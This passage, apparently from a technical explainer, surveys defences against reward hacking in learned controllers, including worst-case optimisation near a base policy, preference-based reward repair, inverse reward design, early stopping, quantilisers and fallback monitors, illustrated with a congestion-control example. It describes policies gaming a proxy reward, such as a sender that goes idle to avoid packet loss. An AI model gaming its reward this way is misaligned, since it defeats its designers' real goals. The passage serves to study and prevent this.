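| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

On the true reward, the new method did slightly worse than ORPO in three environments and better in two. Its worst case was better in every environment, and far better in traffic and COVID. But every worst-case figure in the last column is below zero, so the method still can't guarantee an improvement over the base policy. The figures also leave out states that the base policy never visited, where the possible loss has no limit.

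The set of possible rewards is so large that it includes absurd ones. Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's own quantities with unknown weights. The policy's worst case then rose above zero, to +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in COVID. When they let the true reward include quantities missing from the proxy, such as journey time and political cost, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The narrower set is therefore useful when the designer has the right quantities but is unsure of the weights, but it can't make up for a missing quantity. For example, in the two-sender case, no choice of weights on B's own packets would protect A.

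### When nobody knows the correlation

Both methods need a value for *r*, and a wrong one can make the controller perform worse than the base policy. Liu and colleagues trained their traffic controller with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Its true reward was better than the base policy's −1,004 at 0.3 and 0.4 but worse at the other seven values, falling as low as −1,428. ORPO was less sensitive to *r* because its penalty changes little over most of that range, and its true reward fell below the base policy's at two of the nine values.

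Liu and colleagues chose their final setting by its worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward. This worked in traffic, where they chose 0.3. They call the choice of *r* an important open problem and suggest starting with a moderate value if the designer has no better information.

A designer who can label some of the base policy's behaviour with the true reward can estimate *r* instead. For example, people could rate 50 short clips from calls under Cubic. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.88. Using the lower end is safer, but then a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a gain in true reward only up to a divergence of 1.8, rather than 2.8. The clips should come from different calls, because clips from the same call resemble each other and would make the interval too narrow.

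For a learned proxy, such as a model that predicts ratings, the prediction error gives a rough estimate of *r*, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that *r* is at least 0.8 if the mean squared error under that policy is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward.

### Correcting the reward from people's choices

Staying near the base policy makes little sense if the base policy is bad. If people can tell a good run from a bad one, a designer can use their choices to correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's formula and learn only a correction to it:

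1. Train a policy on the proxy reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, such as the system already in use, and pair up their runs.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Train a neural network to produce a correction for each move from one state to the next, so that the corrected totals agree with all the choices so far.
5. Repeat with the new correction.

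The method assumes that the chance of a person choosing one run over another is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first run's total reward minus the second's. Suppose the proxy is minus loss, and an idle sender's run earns a total reward of 0 while a Cubic run earns −2. The formula gives a 12% chance that the person chooses the Cubic run. If the person does choose it, training might lower the idle run's total by 5, which raises that chance to 95%.

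Raising the Cubic run's total by 5 would fit the choice equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer to lower the worse run's total, because they think reward hacking usually comes from behaviour that the proxy overrates. They train the correction with two penalties, one for any correction to pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly, and one for corrections to the better run in pairs that it ranks wrongly. Both penalties weaken over the rounds, in case that assumption is false.

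The reference policy provides a contrast, so it doesn't have to be good. If it is too poor to reveal the remaining faults, one version of the method can instead compare two other policies, chosen because they differ greatly and either might still be the best.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a whole reward from choices, and needed substantially fewer choices. This makes sense if the designer's formula is wrong in only a few places. However, a program made the choices in these experiments, picking at random with the probabilities that the method assumes. The choices therefore included some chance mistakes, mostly between runs of similar value, but none of the systematic misunderstandings that real people might have.

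Each round also requires new training and new judgements. After the first correction, the idle sender might learn to send one packet every ten seconds, and a person would have to reject that too. A correction can only use what the network receives as input. If people reject runs because A's call froze, but the network sees only B's packets, it can't learn that reason. In a simulator, the designer can solve this by adding A's throughput to the input.

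### Treating the written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a repair in 2017 that needs no new judgements, called inverse reward design. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method infers the intended objective from the written reward and the setting in which training takes place. The idea is that a designer picks a reward that works in the situations the designer has in mind, so the reward is good evidence about those situations and poor evidence about others. It works in four steps:

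1. List the objectives that the designer might have had.
2. For each, estimate how likely the designer would have been to write this particular reward. A reward is more likely if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well on that objective.
3. Use these likelihoods to update the probability of each objective.
4. In a new environment, choose a policy that does acceptably under all the objectives that are still plausible.

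Suppose a designer wants either low loss alone or a balance of throughput, delay and loss, and could have written either minus loss or Aurora's formula as the reward. If the training simulator allows only loads from 0.9 to 1.2, both rewards lead to a load of 0.9 on the toy link. Choosing minus loss is therefore no evidence of which objective the designer wants, and the probability of each stays at 50%. On a network that allows any load, a cautious controller would keep sending, because sending nothing would be terrible if the designer wanted a balance.

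If the simulator had allowed silence, the designer would probably have noticed what minus loss does. Suppose the probability of writing a reward is proportional to e^(3 × score), where the score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the resulting behaviour meets the designer's objective. A designer who wanted a balance would then have written minus loss only 5% of the time. If a designer who wanted only low loss would have chosen either reward equally often, the choice of minus loss lowers the probability that the designer wanted a balance from 50% to about 9%.

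In the original experiments, a simulated robot in small grid worlds used this reasoning to avoid a dangerous terrain that its training maps did not contain. The same caution may make the controller avoid a new situation that is harmless. The method also fails if the real objective isn't on the list. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it further requires the written reward to lead to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment, which it doesn't do in their benchmarks.

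### Stopping training early

If the true reward rises and then falls during training, the designer can use a copy of the policy saved near the peak. To find that copy, the designer saves the policy at regular intervals and picks the one that scores best on a held-out measure of the real goal, such as A's throughput in the two-sender example.

Stopping too soon is usually safer than stopping too late. In the earlier example of a call with 1,000 kilobits per second to share, stopping when the picture has only 700 gives a quality of 10.5, close to the peak of 10.8, while continuing until it has 999 gives 6.9.

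Without a held-out measure, the designer has to assume a limit on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues, whose paper supplied the example of exam marks, derive a stopping rule from such an assumption. They treat each reward as a direction in the space of possible behaviour, and training as a series of moves through it. Suppose the true reward lies within 37 degrees of the proxy. Any move less than 53 degrees from the proxy must then raise the true reward, because it is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. Training stops when every remaining move is 53 degrees or more from the proxy.

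This is closely related to the guarantee for staying near the base policy, where a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. It has the same weakness, which is that a designer who doesn't know the angle has to guess it. A cautious guess can stop training long before the true reward would have fallen.

Early stopping can't help if the true reward falls from the start, because the first copy is then the best one. This would happen to a sender that is already at a sensible load when it begins training on minus loss. Early stopping also works less well when the true reward drops suddenly between two checks, though the designer can still go back to the last good copy.

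### Choosing at random from the better options

Laidlaw and colleagues mention another approach to reward hacking, the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks what the base policy might do by proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the best. With *q* = 10%, nothing can become more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. If the base policy has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 100,000, however high the disaster's proxy reward is.

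In the earlier example of a scoring fault, which affected one candidate in 1,000, picking the top scorer from 10,000 gave an expected objective of 0. A quantiliser does better unless *q* is too small:

| Picks at random from | Share of picks that are faulty | Expected objective |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.39 |
| Top 5% | 2% | 1.62 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The best *q* depends on how common the faults are, which the designer usually doesn't know. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee helps somewhat with one-off choices, because a quantiliser's divergence is 1/*q* − 1. For a proxy with a normal distribution and *r* = 0.8, picking from the top 20% is certain to improve the true reward on average, but picking from the top 10% might not.

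A controller that uses a quantiliser has to apply it to whole runs, which requires a simulator that can predict them. If the controller instead picks from the top 10% of actions separately in each interval, a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, and the protection soon disappears. A quantiliser also inherits the base policy's ordinary faults. If half of what the base policy does is harmful and the proxy rates it highly, every option in the top 10% may be harmful.

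### Falling back to a conventional controller

All these methods change the policy or its training. A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and hand control to a conventional algorithm, such as Cubic, when something looks wrong. This requires a monitor, a threshold for switching to the conventional algorithm and another for switching back, set far enough apart that the system doesn't flip back and forth. REGUARD's runtime rules are a milder version, since they adjust the learned controller's action instead of handing control to another algorithm.

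The gain lost by switching to Cubic depends on how often the system switches. If the learned controller delivers 10% more than Cubic but the system uses Cubic 30% of the time, the average gain is at most about 7%. Some of those switches may be mistakes. For example, a monitor that reacts to packet loss would switch to Cubic on a link with random loss, where Cubic leaves much of the capacity idle.

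The monitor also has to track something other than the proxy. A sender trained on minus loss could stop sending without triggering any alarm based on loss or delay, but an alarm for throughput below a set minimum would detect this at once. To protect A, the monitor would need information from A or from the device that manages the shared buffer, because B's measurements don't include how much A receives.

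Switching doesn't undo harm already done. If B has filled the 600-packet buffer by the time the monitor reacts, the queue takes four seconds to empty even if B stops sending, and longer if Cubic takes over. The threshold therefore has to trigger the switch while the queue is still growing, before the buffer fills and drops packets.
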